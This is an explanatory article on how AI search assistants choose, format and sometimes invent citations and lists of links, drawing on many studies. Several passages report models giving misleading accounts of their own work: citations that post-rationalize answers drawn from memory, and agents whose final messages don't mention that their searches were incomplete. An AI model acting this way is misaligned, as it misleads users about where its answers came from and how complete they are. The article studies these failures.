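In several of the experiments below, the software gives each source a short identifier, and the model writes that identifier in a marker after a sentence. The software then replaces the marker with a link to the stored address. The model doesn't write the address, so it can't get the address wrong. It can still write the wrong identifier, which gives the user a working link to a page that doesn't support the sentence.

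### Three citation formats

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each document how their APIs return citations. OpenAI uses an annotation called url_citation, which contains the page's address, its title, and the character positions where the part of the answer that uses the source starts and ends. The annotation doesn't quote the page, so readers have to open the link to check the answer against it. OpenAI requires developers to show these citations as prominent, clickable links.

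Google returns two lists with Gemini's answers. The groundingChunks list contains the sources, and the groundingSupports list gives the source numbers for each segment of the answer. In Google's example, a user asks who won Euro 2024, the European football championship. The sentence saying that Spain beat England 2–1 cites Al Jazeera, and the next, about Spain's record fourth title, cites Al Jazeera and UEFA. The lists show how many websites Gemini cites for each statement, but they give only the website's name as the title and a Google redirect as the address. Chen and Koudas found that some redirects had expired, which left them with the name of the website but not the page.

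The character positions in Google's example are wrong. The first sentence has 56 characters, but its segment ends at position 85, and the second segment ends at 210 although the whole answer has only 126. Google provides code that inserts links at these positions, working backward from the end so that earlier positions don't shift. Here, the code would put the first link inside the word "record" in the second sentence. This is probably a careless example and not how Gemini behaves, but a similar error in a real answer would attach a good source to the wrong claim.

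Anthropic attaches citations to blocks of text, as in the Shannon example, so it doesn't need positions. It is also the only one of the three to include an excerpt from the source, in a field called cited_text, though the excerpt in that example confirmed only half of the sentence.

| Format | Part of the answer it marks | Information about the source | What a reader can check without opening the page |
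|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's url_citation | A range of characters | Address and title | Whether the source looks suitable |
| Gemini's groundingSupports | A text segment | Website name and address of each numbered source | Which websites Gemini offers for each segment |
| Anthropic's cited_text | A block of text | Address, title and up to 150 characters of text | Whether the excerpt supports the block, or part of it |

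### Citing while writing or afterwards

An assistant can choose its sources as it writes, or finish the answer and then look for pages that match. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches on four datasets and found a consistent trade-off between how much of the answer has citations and how often those citations are correct. Retrieval had the largest effect on quality in both approaches, which makes sense because neither can cite a good page that the search didn't find.

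The two approaches also differ in what a reader can learn from a citation. If a system looks for a source only after writing a sentence, the sentence can't have come from that source. For example, a model might write from memory that a heat pump loses half its efficiency at −20 °C, and the system might then find a page that supports the claim. The reader could use the link to check the claim, but not to learn how the model arrived at it.

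The citation formats don't show which approach a product uses. Google's sample code adds links to finished text, but Gemini may have already chosen the sources while writing it. Some systems combine approaches. Cohere's Command R+ model first predicts which documents are relevant and which it should cite. It then writes the answer without citations, and finally writes it again with them.

### Support and origin

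*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes correct citations from faithful ones in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A citation is correct if the page supports the statement. It is faithful if it also records where the statement came from, meaning that the system retrieved the page and the page causally affected the statement.

Wallat and colleagues give the example of a model that says the capital of Germany is Berlin and cites a page that says the same. If the model got the answer from the page, the citation is faithful. If the answer came from the model's training and the model then picked a page that agreed, the citation is correct but unfaithful, which they call post-rationalization. The user sees the same sentence and link in both cases. The model might also cite a page about Berlin's nightlife just because it contains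 the word "Berlin", and that citation would be wrong.

Someone who wants to verify one fact needs only a page that supports it. Where the answer came from matters more when what the model learned in training may be out of date or when sources disagree. For example, a model that learned an old efficiency figure for a heat pump might cite an old test that confirms it and ignore a newer one that doesn't. The citation would be correct, but the user would wrongly assume that the answer reflected what the search had found.

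### Testing where a statement came from

Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+ on real users' questions, giving it five Wikipedia passages for each. They took a short phrase that the model had cited a source for, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of a different passage, and asked the question again. The bare phrase contained no information, so the model had no good reason to cite the altered passage for it.

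When the model repeated its earlier statement, it often cited the altered passage anyway. It did so 12 percent of the time if the passage was a random one, 57 percent if it had judged the passage relevant but not cited it, and 55 percent if it had cited the passage for something else.

In the experiment, 57 percent of the planted phrases attracted a citation. This doesn't measure how many ordinary citations are unfaithful, so it doesn't support the claim in the paper's abstract that up to 57 percent of citations lack faithfulness. The passage that Command R+ had originally cited was still available, so the model may have taken its answer from there and then added a second, bad citation. The experiment is good evidence that the model often cites by matching words, but weaker evidence that its answers came from memory.

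*Cited but Unused* (2026) tests more directly where a fact in an answer came from, by changing that fact in the passages. In the heat-pump example, the researchers would find a coefficient of performance of 2.1 in both the answer and the passages, change it to 1.6 throughout the passages and their titles, and ask again. If the model answers 1.6, it used the passages, and if it still answers 2.1, it relied on memory. They discard cases where the model gives both values or neither, and they leave out questions that already contain the value.

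This method also has a weakness, because a false value may change the behavior it is meant to measure. A model might rely on a passage that fits what it learned in training but reject the same passage once a figure in it looks wrong. The test would then count the answer as coming from memory, although the original passage influenced it.

Another approach is to examine the model's internal computation, since the text alone can't show whether the model used a document. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) does this, partly because models may use shortcuts to choose citations, such as matching names in the question to names in a document.

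Training a model to search for correct answers doesn't seem to make its citations more faithful. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) compared three search agents, including Search-R1, with the models they were trained from. The rate of post-rationalization showed no clear change in 11 of 12 comparisons, and in the other it was 3 points higher for an agent called R-Search than for its original model. A small improvement is possible, since the uncertainty on some datasets is several points in either direction. But there is little reason to expect one, because the training rewards don't depend on whether the cited passage produced the sentence.

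### From 26 pages to three

In the replay by Chen and Koudas, ChatGPT's model cited an average of three of the 26 pages that its search returned per question. All 22,315 citations were to pages that the search had returned.

The model was generally more likely to cite pages that ranked higher in its own search results. It cited 43.8 percent of the pages in first place, 12.2 percent in places 6 to 10 and 3.5 percent in places 11 to 20. In the smaller market for business software, the figures were 57.1 percent for first place and 8.3 percent for places 11 to 20. The model was also much more likely to cite a page that turned up in several searches for the same question.

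A page's rank only partly explains whether the model cites it. By one statistical measure, rank accounted for 26.8 percent of the model's choices, and adding everything the researchers knew about the pages' content raised this to only 32.5 percent. At equal rank, the odds of a citation were 1.71 times as high for companies' own pages as for others. They were about a third as high for comparison pages and slightly lower still for Reddit threads. These figures come from questions about internet providers, where a company's page may be the best source for a price. Favoring company pages would be unhelpful to someone looking for independent heat-pump tests.

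The selection also varies widely between runs. When the researchers asked the same question twice on one day, the pages ChatGPT's model cited overlapped by 15 percent. Two answers that each cite three pages and share one overlap by 20 percent, so the typical pair shares less than one page in three. Most of this variation may come from the search step, because the model writes new queries each time.

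The number of links differs between companies too. In the 90 days of answers to the internet questions, ChatGPT's model cited an average of 2.0 pages per answer and Gemini's cited 10.1. Perplexity's cited nothing in 96 percent of its answers. These results come from APIs, and the Perplexity figure doesn't match what most of its users see.

In a test of how well OpenAI's API represents the ChatGPT app, the API matched the websites the app cited more often than the exact pages (Southern, 2026, *OpenAI's API Only Partly Matched ChatGPT's Citations, Paper Finds*). Unlike in the replay, about 5 percent of the addresses ChatGPT cited in the conversations collected by Amani and colleagues weren't in its search results. They attribute such links to parametric knowledge, but some could instead have come from the user or from earlier in the conversation.

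### Does the order of the sources matter?

Search systems are designed to rank the best pages first, so a model that chose citations by quality alone would still cite the first page most often. To isolate the effect of position, Chen and Koudas turned off search and gave the models eight real sources for each of 100 questions. They showed each source as a title and the three paragraphs closest to the question, and rotated the sources so that each one appeared in every position.

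ChatGPT's model cited the same source in 60 percent of answers when that source came first and 43 percent when it came last. Gemini's model cited it in 57 to 59 percent of answers, whatever its position. Order is only part of the reason ChatGPT's model cites top results so often, because even with the order shuffled, it was more likely to cite sources that its search had originally ranked high.

Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *CITECHOICE*, found a smaller effect with a larger model, GPT-5.4. They had it answer 129 everyday questions using a search tool that returned five pages at a time. It cited 85.1 percent of the pages that first appeared at the top of the results and 42.8 percent of those that first appeared fifth, a gap of 42.3 points. The researchers then found pairs of pages from the same search that supported the same required fact, swapped their positions and had the model write a new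 answer with the rest of the conversation unchanged.

Across 113 pairs, moving a page above its competitor raised its chance of being cited by 7.9 percentage points. That increase could be random, since it wasn't statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. In a separate set of 56 pairs, the difference was zero, with a margin of error of ±5.4 points. Most of the original gap therefore probably comes from better pages ranking higher, rather than from the model being more likely to cite pages it reads first.

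The two studies don't necessarily contradict each other. Chen and Koudas compared first place with last among eight sources, while many of the swaps in CITECHOICE moved a page by only one or two places. The studies also used different models, which can matter a lot, as Gemini's lack of an order effect shows. The results may also differ because Selvam and Ghosh had GPT-5.4 cite thoroughly, with a median of 29 citation markers per answer spread over six pages. A page in a low position is more likely to be cited in such an answer than in one with three links.

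Layout had a clearer effect than order in CITECHOICE, but mainly on how often the model cited a page. CITECHOICE used another model to rewrite one page from each pair in two ways, as continuous prose and as text with headings and lists or a table. The structured version got 0.50 more citations per answer. In one pair, both pages explained that some travelers need a passport valid for six more months. The model never cited the rewritten page when it was in prose but cited it three or four times when it was structured, and it cited the competing page either way. Across all pairs, the structured version was 4.5 percentage points more likely to get at least one citation, but this difference could easily be chance.

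Selvam and Ghosh also had the model regenerate some answers under identical conditions. Whether it cited a page changed 15 percent of the time. So if a publisher edits a page and it gains or loses a link in a single answer, the edit may not be the cause.

### Websites the model already knows

In Chen and Koudas's replay, 47 percent of the ChatGPT model's citations went to websites that it had also recommended for the same question with search off. As a baseline, the researchers compared the citations with the websites it had named for a different question, and 25 percent matched. This accounts for large companies that the model would name for almost any question about home internet.

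The 22-point difference has at least two possible explanations. The model may favor websites it can recall, or its memory and its search may both find the websites most relevant to the question. At equal rank, websites the model had named had 1.60 times the odds of being cited, which gives some support to the first explanation. But rank is only a rough measure of relevance, so this doesn't rule out the second.

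Hiding the websites' names from the model would help separate the two. Chen and Koudas hid publishers' names in an experiment on how models rank products, and this changed the rankings only slightly more than repeating the same prompt did. Brand names had a larger effect. A similar experiment on citations would be more informative.

Amani and colleagues found a related pattern in the donated conversations, where assistants tended to cite pages from domains that ranked higher in Tranco, a list of the web's most popular sites, than the domains in the search results as a whole. The researchers describe this as a preference for more authoritative sources, but Tranco measures popularity. A large retailer would rank far above a small laboratory that tests heat pumps, although the laboratory has the evidence the user asked for.

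### Citation rates

The citation rate is the share of retrieved pages that an assistant cites. Amani and colleagues calculated it for both the donated conversations and their API test.

| Platform | Pages cited per reply, conversations | Citation rate, conversations | Citation rate, API |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 4.9 | 34.1% | Not available |
| Claude | 3.5 | 19.9% | 39.7% |
| ChatGPT | 4.0 | 13.3% | 10.6% |
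| Grok | 0.7 | 1.8% | 25.5% |

DeepSeek's rate in the conversations is more than twice ChatGPT's, but it cites only about one more page per reply. Most of the difference comes from the number of results, which averaged 14 per reply for DeepSeek and 28 for ChatGPT. (The higher ChatGPT figure in an earlier section, 43, covers only prompts with recorded queries.)

Grok's rate is 1.8 percent in the conversations and 25.5 percent through the API. The API test used a newer model than many of the conversations did, and the app may have different instructions about citing. The companies' data exports record different details, so some of Grok's links may be missing from users' donated histories. The API rates also cover different prompts for each model. On the prompts for which every model searched, Claude's rate falls to 31.8 percent, but the order of the platforms stays the same.

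A thorough search often lowers the citation rate because it brings in more pages to reject, so a high rate isn't better in itself. An assistant that retrieves 40 pages about heat pumps and links to the five independent tests among them has a rate of 12.5 percent, while one that retrieves five sellers' pages and links to all of them has a rate of 100 percent.

A low rate can also mean that the assistant used pages without crediting them. *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (2025) measures the gap between the number of relevant pages a system visited and the number it cited. It estimates that each additional page increases the expected gap by 13 percent, so ten more pages would more than triple it. Amani and colleagues found that 14 to 53 percent of claims from ChatGPT, Claude and Grok were supported only by pages that the search returned but the answer didn't cite.

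Neither study shows how many of those uncited pages contributed to the answer. A page, cited or not, may agree with a claim that the model took from memory. Researchers could test this by changing a fact in the uncited pages, as *Cited but Unused* does with retrieved passages, and checking whether the answer changes.

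## Composing a list of links

For some requests, the list of links is the answer. These include the heat-pump request, requests for reading lists or product recommendations, and any request to find every member of a group. A missing link leaves such an answer incomplete, while a missing source may do little harm to an ordinary answer because the other sources still support the text.

### What goes on the list

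An assistant first has to decide what qualifies for the list. If it decides halfway through that a university test with some manufacturer funding counts as independent, it should reconsider the reports it already rejected because of such funding.

The assistant also has to merge duplicates. One field trial may appear online as a report, a journal article, a press release and a copy on a ministry's website, and listing all four would make one test look like four. But two reports with almost the same title may describe different winters and should be listed separately. *DeepSearchQA* (Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) calls this skill entity resolution and reports that assistants often inflate their lists by failing at it.

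Deciding when to stop is harder because nothing on the open web marks the end of a search, so the assistant has to judge whether it has found all the tests. Some assistants stop too early. In one of Gupta and colleagues' examples, GPT-5 Pro found a spreadsheet that seemed to have all the airport data it needed, replied that it couldn't open the file, and gave up. Google's Deep Research agent had the same problem, but it tried other sources and got part of the answer. Other assistants search for too long and add doubtful items to be safe.

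The assistant could list the newest test first, or the coldest, or the one that best fits the request. Many readers will assume that the first link is the best, so the assistant should say so if it orders the links another way.

A one-line description can contain several claims. "Independent field trial at −25 °C" has three, about who ran the test, where it took place and how cold it was. A model that read only a snippet may have evidence only for the temperature.

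### Written lists and displayed lists

A model can write a list of links itself, choosing the pages and describing them. The software can also display a list, such as the panel that opens when a user clicks ChatGPT's Sources button. Google's Web Guide combines the two.

The addresses in a sources panel come from the search system, while a model writing addresses from memory can invent them. But the panel isn't a substitute for a chosen list, because it may include pages that the model rejected or never opened, and it doesn't explain why a page meets the user's criteria. Someone who wants more heat-pump tests could reasonably look through the panel for leads, but would have to check who ran each test.

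### Precision and recall

Two measures describe the quality of a list, and a third combines them:

precision = good links / all links on the list

recall = good links / all qualifying pages that exist

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose 20 pages on the web qualify for the heat-pump list, and the assistant gives ten links, eight of which qualify. Precision is 8/10 = 0.80 and recall is 8/20 = 0.40. F1 is 2 × 0.80 × 0.40 / 1.20 = 0.53. The table compares this list with two other invented ones.

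| List | Links | Good links | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant's list | 10 | 8 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| Everything its searches returned | 26 | 12 | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Ten links, all good | 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

The assistant's list and the full search results have almost the same F1 but suit different people. Someone who wants a few reports to read would prefer the ten links. A researcher reviewing all the evidence might accept 14 bad links to get four more good ones. A limit of ten links also keeps recall at 0.50 or below, however well the assistant chooses.

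Readers can detect poor precision by opening the links, and in this example they would find two that don't belong. Opening the links doesn't reveal poor recall, because nothing on the page mentions the 12 missing reports. Calculating recall requires knowing how many qualifying pages exist, which is usually what the user wanted to find out.

The assistant has the same problem because, as *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026) points out, search tools rarely report their recall, so an agent "cannot know what it did not see". Amani and colleagues found that each platform's search engine returns a limited number of results, so one search may not cover all 20 qualifying pages even if every result is good.

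This difference in what people notice could also affect training. If a company rewards a model for answers that users rate highly, a bad link may lower the reward more than a missing one, and the model may learn to write short, safe lists.

### Tests with a known complete list

To measure recall, researchers have to assemble the complete list themselves. *WideSearch* (Wong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does this for 200 requests, half in English and half in Chinese, based on real users' queries. Each answer is a table. One task is to list every concert on Taylor Swift's tours from January 2010 to May 2025, with the date, tour, country, city and venue. The correct table has 533 entries. On a sample of 100 tasks, people took an average of two hours and 20 minutes and consulted an average of 44 web pages per task.

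Wong and colleagues calculate F1 for the individual cells and count how many tables are entirely correct. In 2025, the best system got only 5.1 percent of the tables entirely correct. In a test on 20 tables, people working alone with any tools they liked got 20 percent entirely correct. The assistants' recall was clearly lower than their precision. The models often failed to split a request into enough searches, or stopped searching after one search found little.

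A perfect table is a very strict requirement. The average English task has 939 cells. If a system got each cell right 99.9 percent of the time, and its errors were independent, it would produce a perfect table of that size only 39 percent of the time.

OpenRouter, which gives developers access to many models through one API, tested newer models in August 2026. According to OpenRouter's *WideSearch*, GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest F1 for cells, 84.0 percent, and completed 21 of 100 tables. People in the original test scored about the same on cells, 82.4 percent, although they worked on fewer tables. The models read only excerpts from search results, so a system that opens pages might do better. But the questions have been public since 2025, so a model may have learned some of the answers in training.

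One of OpenRouter's examples shows how poor recall can escape notice. The task was to list the abortion clinics operating within 65 miles of an address in Fresno, California, in 2024. The correct table had six clinics. The answer had only three, all of which belonged on the list. A reader who checked every row would have found one mistake, in a clinic's Saturday hours, but not the three missing clinics.

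Gupta and colleagues' benchmark is closer to an ordinary request for a list. It has 900 questions in 17 fields. One example is which countries have between one and two million people, a life expectancy of at least 75 and a measles immunization rate of at least 85 percent. An answer is fully correct only if it includes every correct item and nothing else. When the benchmark came out in January 2026, Google's Deep Research agent led with an F1 of 81.9 percent, but only 66.1 percent of its answers were fully correct. Another 10.3 percent had every correct item plus at least one wrong one.

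Scores have risen since then. Moonshot's Kimi K3 reached an F1 of 95.0 percent in July 2026, according to LLM Reference's *DeepSearchQA*. In OpenRouter's tests the next month, Claude Opus 5 gave fully correct answers to 77.0 percent of the questions it received (OpenRouter's *DeepSearchQA*). The two scores can't be compared directly, because F1 gives credit for partly correct lists and OpenRouter's measure doesn't.

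OpenRouter also varied how many turns a model could take, which limits how much it can search. The table shows the share of complete answers when the models used Perplexity's search system.

| Maximum turns | DeepSearchQA, GPT-5.6 Sol | DeepSearchQA, Claude Opus 5 | WideSearch, GPT-5.6 Sol | WideSearch, Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.1% | 38.9% | 13.0% | 10.0% |
| 5 | 59.8% | 64.7% | 18.0% | 13.1% |
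| 25 | 73.6% | 76.5% | 21.0% | 20.2% |

More searching helped both models on both benchmarks. For Claude Opus 5 on DeepSearchQA, going from one turn to 25 nearly doubled the share of complete lists but raised the cost per question from 9 cents to $1.69. A company that answers millions of requests a day therefore has a financial reason to stop searching early.

A single missing query can leave correct answers off a list. In one example, a model was asked which universities ranked in the world top 20, the US top 10 and the world top 10 for arts and humanities in the QS rankings for 2021. It never searched separately for the US ranking and found only Harvard and Yale, missing Columbia, Princeton and Stanford. It gave its confidence as 55 percent, which gave the user some warning.

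### Lists without an official end

The questions in these benchmarks have definite answers, which makes them easier than many real requests. *Ko-WideSearch* (2026), a Korean benchmark, explicitly requires each question to describe a closed, finite set for which an authoritative complete list exists. An assistant that finds the list has solved most of the problem. Agents in that test were much better at identifying the members of a set than at filling in all the details about them.

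No authority keeps a list of independent heat-pump tests. Academic reading lists are a closer comparison, and the results for those are much worse. *ScholarQuest* (2026) compared research agents that search for papers. The best found on average 40.5 percent of the relevant papers when there were 5 to 25, and 27.8 percent when there were 151 to 200. The agents had limited search budgets, which lowers these percentages most when there are many papers to find. They are also specialized research systems, and the newest consumer products may do better.

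### Finding every document in a collection

An assistant might miss pages on the web because its search engine lacks them. *MExAS* (Zhang, Roth and Wolfson, 2026) ruled out this cause by giving agents whole collections of documents and no internet access. The agents had to find every document that met a condition, such as every medical paper that reported kidney injury as a reaction to a drug. The ten collections had between 4,676 and 290,956 documents, of which about 5 percent qualified.

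The researchers tested two OpenAI models in the coding agent Codex, and Claude Opus 5.5 in Anthropic's equivalent, Claude Code. For comparison, they made a cheaper model, GPT-6 Luna, read everything. These results are for random halves of each collection. The last column compares the amount of text the agent read and wrote with the size of the collection.

| System | Precision | Recall | Text processed / collection size |
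|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 64.9% | 62.8% | 0.06 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 65.0% | 69.6% | 0.08 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 60.9% | 81.9% | 2.56 |
| GPT-6 Luna, reading everything | 43.5% | 80.8% | 1.61 |

The OpenAI models in Codex read a small sample, wrote rules to pick out promising documents and had a program apply those rules to the rest. This is cheap but misses relevant documents that don't match the rules. In one run on the largest collection, GPT-6.1 Sol received no text from 287,809 of the 290,956 documents. Claude usually divided the collection among dozens of copies of a smaller model. This found more but cost about nine times as much as GPT-6.1 Sol.

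The cheaper approach missed far more of the right answers when the collection was larger. With a tenth of the documents, the two OpenAI models found 80 and 84 percent of the right answers, but with the full collections they found 48 and 53 percent. Claude's recall barely changed. On three of the tasks, most of the documents the OpenAI models missed were ones they had never seen. When an agent had seen most of a qualifying document, it listed the document 91 percent of the time.

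Zhang and colleagues also gave the agents samples of 100 documents, half of which qualified, and F1 rose to about 93 percent. They conclude that searching a collection exhaustively is much harder than judging single documents. The fall in recall supports this, but the fall in precision is weaker evidence because precision depends on how rare qualifying documents are. A model that accepts 93 percent of qualifying documents and wrongly accepts 7 percent of the others has a precision of 93 percent when half the documents qualify. When only 5 percent qualify, its precision is 41 percent, close to what GPT-6 Luna scored when it read everything.

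The same arithmetic applies to the heat-pump list. Most pages that mention heat pumps and cold weather aren't independent tests, so an assistant that checks hundreds of them will probably include some that don't belong, even if it rarely misjudges a page.

The agents also differed in how often they reported gaps. In 184 of 200 runs, the OpenAI models' final messages didn't acknowledge that the search was incomplete. In 72 of 100 runs, Claude stated that its results might be incomplete, and in another 27 it mentioned some limitation. A warning is better than none, but one that comes with nearly every list doesn't help a user distinguish a nearly complete list from one missing half its items.

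### Asking the same question again

Repeating a request can show how much a list of links depends on chance. In Chen and Koudas's replay, the pages that ChatGPT's model cited for the same question on the same day overlapped by only 15 percent.

Sources vary far less when averaged over many answers than they do from one answer to the next. Over the full 90 days, the number of times each page was a source on odd days correlated at 0.82 with the number on even days. Some pages are therefore consistently popular sources, even though any one answer may omit them.

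But that popularity fades. Chen and Koudas divided the 90 days into two-week periods and measured how much of the variation in citations among pages of the same website was shared between two periods.

| Model | Next two-week period | Ten weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 40% | 14% |
| Gemini | 47% | 29% |
| Perplexity | 22% | 0% |

These figures measure how closely a page's popularity in one period matches its popularity in another, so 14 percent doesn't mean that 14 percent of the pages reappeared. Perplexity's figure of zero is based on few citations. Even so, someone who asks for recommended internet providers in July can't expect the same question to produce the same list in September.

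In *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility*, Sielinski (2026) proposes treating each answer as a random sample from the answers an assistant might give. He works for IQRush, a company with an interest in this kind of measurement. He sent 200 queries on each of three topics (bird feeders, running gear and multivitamins) to Gemini, Perplexity and OpenAI's SearchGPT every day for nine days. Between two answers to the same query, the typical overlap in cited websites was about 30 percent for Gemini, 33 to 40 percent for SearchGPT and 50 percent for Perplexity. These figures are higher than Chen and Koudas's 15 percent at least partly because two different pages from one website count as a match.

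Changes to the web explain little of this variation. Sielinski also repeated the running-gear queries every ten minutes for about four hours, and the cited websites still varied, although few pages could have changed in that time.

A small difference between two websites' shares of citations may mean nothing. In one batch of 200 running-gear queries, Tom's Guide received about 9.5 percent of SearchGPT's citations (margin of error 5.5 to 12.5 percent) and Runner's World about 6 percent (4 to 8 percent). These ranges overlap, so that batch alone couldn't establish which website SearchGPT cited more. Tom's Guide stayed in first place across 25 batches taken ten minutes apart, with roughly 9.4 to 12.5 percent, which established that SearchGPT cited it more. For bird feeders, a single day's results were badly misleading, because National Geographic received 3.2 percent of Gemini's citations on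 the first day and almost none on the other eight.

Sielinski estimates that measuring a website's share of citations to within a range of five percentage points takes 40 to 50 queries on Gemini, about 100 on Perplexity and at least 150 on SearchGPT. Someone looking for heat-pump tests won't ask that many times, but asking two or three times in new conversations is easy, and combining the lists should raise recall.

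The overlap also gives a rough idea of how much is missing. Suppose two lists have eight good links each and share three. If the two searches were independent, we would estimate that 8 × 8 / 3, or about 21, pages qualify. Biologists estimate animal populations in much the same way, by marking and releasing some animals and counting how many marked ones turn up in the next catch. For web searches, the estimate will usually be too low, because both searches tend to return the same prominent pages and rarely find the obscure ones. Still, two lists with little in common are a strong sign that neither is complete.

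### Brand names and the order of a list

The order of a list of recommended products matters as much as which products are on it. Chen and Koudas tested whether a brand's name affects its place in the list when the facts stay the same. They gave the models 60 sets of five products. Each set had a real question, product descriptions of equal length and one excerpt per product from an outside source. The researchers sometimes hid the brand names.

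Each answer had only three places in the top three, so showing the names could help some brands only by hurting others. Rankings also vary when the prompt stays the same, so the researchers used the difference between two identical prompts as a baseline. For ChatGPT's model, showing the names changed how often products reached the top three by 2.1 times as much as repeating the prompt did. For Gemini's, the change was 3.3 times as large as the baseline.

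ChatGPT's model put the cable company Spectrum in the top three 33 percentage points less often when the company's name was visible. Google Fiber gained 12 points, and Loopio, a small software vendor, gained 16, so the effect doesn't simply favor large companies.

Some of this may be reasonable, because the questions about home internet were written for a company that sells fiber connections, and a model that recognizes Spectrum as a cable company has a reason to rank it lower. But the researchers also assigned names to the descriptions at random and told the model that the names carried no information. The same description still reached the top three in 80 percent of answers under one name and 39 percent under another, so the model either ignored the instruction or could not follow it.

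ChatGPT also mentions brands that don't appear on any page it cites. This happened in 46 percent of the cases where its model named a brand that the user hadn't. Some of those brands may have appeared on pages that the model retrieved but didn't cite. However, among brands with the same level of support from cited pages, those that the model had recommended with search turned off had 5.8 times the odds of being mentioned, which suggests that the model's memory plays a large part.

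Little-known companies depend more on search. A cited page from an outside source that named a vendor of specialized business software multiplied the odds that ChatGPT's model would name that vendor by almost 40, compared with about four for the large internet providers.

The order is also less stable when the assistant searches the web than when it works from fixed facts. When ChatGPT's model ranked products twice from the same descriptions, about one pair of products in eight changed places. When it searched the web for its own evidence, the share rose to more than one in five. These experiments used small models, and larger ones may give less weight to names. A user can ask the assistant to rank products by a stated measure, such as efficiency at −20 °C, and to show the figure beside each link so that a wrong order is easy to spot.

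### What the user needs with the list

A list is more useful if the assistant explains how it was made. For the heat-pump request, a few sentences would be enough: "These eight reports cover tests at −15 °C or below, and I found no manufacturer funding in any of them. I ran five searches, all in English, and couldn't open two promising reports. There are probably others I didn't find."

Users can check the criteria and object if they meant something different by "independent" or "very cold". They can also see from the list of searches what hasn't been searched. They might then ask for tests in Norwegian or Finnish, since Norway and Finland have cold winters and good reasons to test heat pumps. The software should copy the queries from its own records.

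The assistant should call a list complete only if it has compared the list with an authoritative one, such as an official register, or has checked every item in a closed collection. *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* recommends that search tools report whether their results are complete, so that later steps don't treat the first page of results as the full set. For most requests on the open web, no search tool could accurately report that its results are complete, so the assistant should present its list as a sample.

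## Links that were invented or no longer work

Some links in an assistant's answer lead only to an error page. If the page once existed but has since disappeared, the address is a stale URL. If the page never existed and the model made up the address, it is a hallucinated URL. The user sees the same error either way, but stale URLs need a fresher search index, while hallucinated URLs need a different way of producing links.

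### How an assistant with search can give a false address

A model can write a web address piece by piece, like any other text. Even when the right address is in the context window, the model has to copy it exactly, and one wrong digit can break it. The model may also write an address from memory or guess what it would probably look like. Law (2025), in *New Study*, gives examples from his employer, the search-marketing company Ahrefs. Visitors sent by AI assistants often tried to open /blog/internal-links/ and /blog/newsletter/ on its website. Neither page exists, but both addresses look right because Ahrefs writes about internal links and has a newsletter.

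The source identifiers described earlier prevent invented links because the software inserts the stored address, but the search index can still supply an address that no longer works.

Research agents have more opportunities to damage a web address because they often pass text through several models. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) compares this to the telephone game. One model summarizes pages, another turns the summaries into notes with citations, and a third assembles the report. In Nvidia's AI-Q system, 84.7 percent of the errors the paper traced in final reports began with the third model. Those errors were unsupported claims and missing or inadequate citations, not dead links, but addresses could also be damaged when several models retype them.

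In 2024, Nieman Lab reported that ChatGPT was making up addresses for major investigations by Business Insider, even though OpenAI had a licensing deal covering the publication. The next year, Columbia Journalism Review published a test of eight AI search tools on news articles. Gemini and Grok 3 gave invented or broken addresses in most of their answers, according to Search Engine Land's *AI search engines often make up citations and answers*.

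### Counting failed links in research answers

Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, set out to separate invented links from stale ones. They took existing answers to 100 research questions in English and Chinese, written by eight models with search and two research agents. The models included GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which date from 2024 and 2025 and are now several generations old. The researchers classified each link in three steps:

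1. A program requests the address from the website. If it gets a page, the link works.
2. If it gets an error or no reply, the link counts as not working. The exception is error 403, "forbidden", which usually means that the site blocks bots.
3. For links that don't work, the program looks for a copy in the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's collection of old web pages. The link is stale if there is a copy and hallucinated if there is none.

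Depending on the model, 5 to 18 percent of links didn't work, and the test labeled 3 to 13 percent as hallucinated. Rao and colleagues report a total of 53,090 addresses from the ten systems, but their counts for those ten add up to 23,269. The larger number apparently covers all 23 systems in the dataset, including the 13 they left out of the analysis.

The hallucination rate was 10.7 percent for the research agents and 4.8 percent for the models with search. The agents' higher rate was mostly due to Google's agent, which had a rate of 13.3 percent and supplied almost three quarters of the agents' links. OpenAI's agent had a rate of 3.5 percent, lower than six of the eight models with search. Google's agent also gave 113 links per question, so at its hallucination rate a typical report would contain about 15 hallucinated URLs, compared with one or two in a report from OpenAI's agent.

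Rao and colleagues suggest that Google's agent may blend patterns from the addresses it retrieves. For example, an agent that has seen the addresses of a test institute's 2023 and 2024 reports might produce a plausible address for a 2025 report. OpenAI's agent may be restricted to pages it has visited. The researchers can't verify either explanation without inside access to the products.

Some pages may also have disappeared after the answers were written but before the links were checked. According to Pew Research Center's *When Online Content Disappears* (2024), 8 percent of pages that existed in 2023 and 38 percent of those from 2013 were gone by October 2023.

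A second dataset has 168,021 addresses from Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, which answered expert questions in 32 fields. Overall, 8.2 percent of the addresses didn't work, and the rate ranged from 5.4 percent in business to 11.4 percent in theology. Among Claude's medical links, 17.4 percent didn't work. Rao and colleagues call the addresses citations, but extracted them from the APIs' records of search results and sources. The rates therefore reflect the search systems more than the models' ability to write an address.

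GPT-5.1's failure rate depends heavily on how Reddit links are counted. Reddit limits automated requests, so many of its pages failed the check. After opening some by hand, the researchers counted all 15,273 Reddit links as working, which gave a failure rate of 8.5 percent. Counting them all as failures would have raised it to 26.7 percent.

### Is the hallucination rate a lower bound?

Rao and colleagues describe their hallucination rates as conservative lower bounds. They acknowledge that their method counts a real page as invented if it disappeared before the Wayback Machine copied it, but they consider this overcounting smaller than the errors that cause undercounting.

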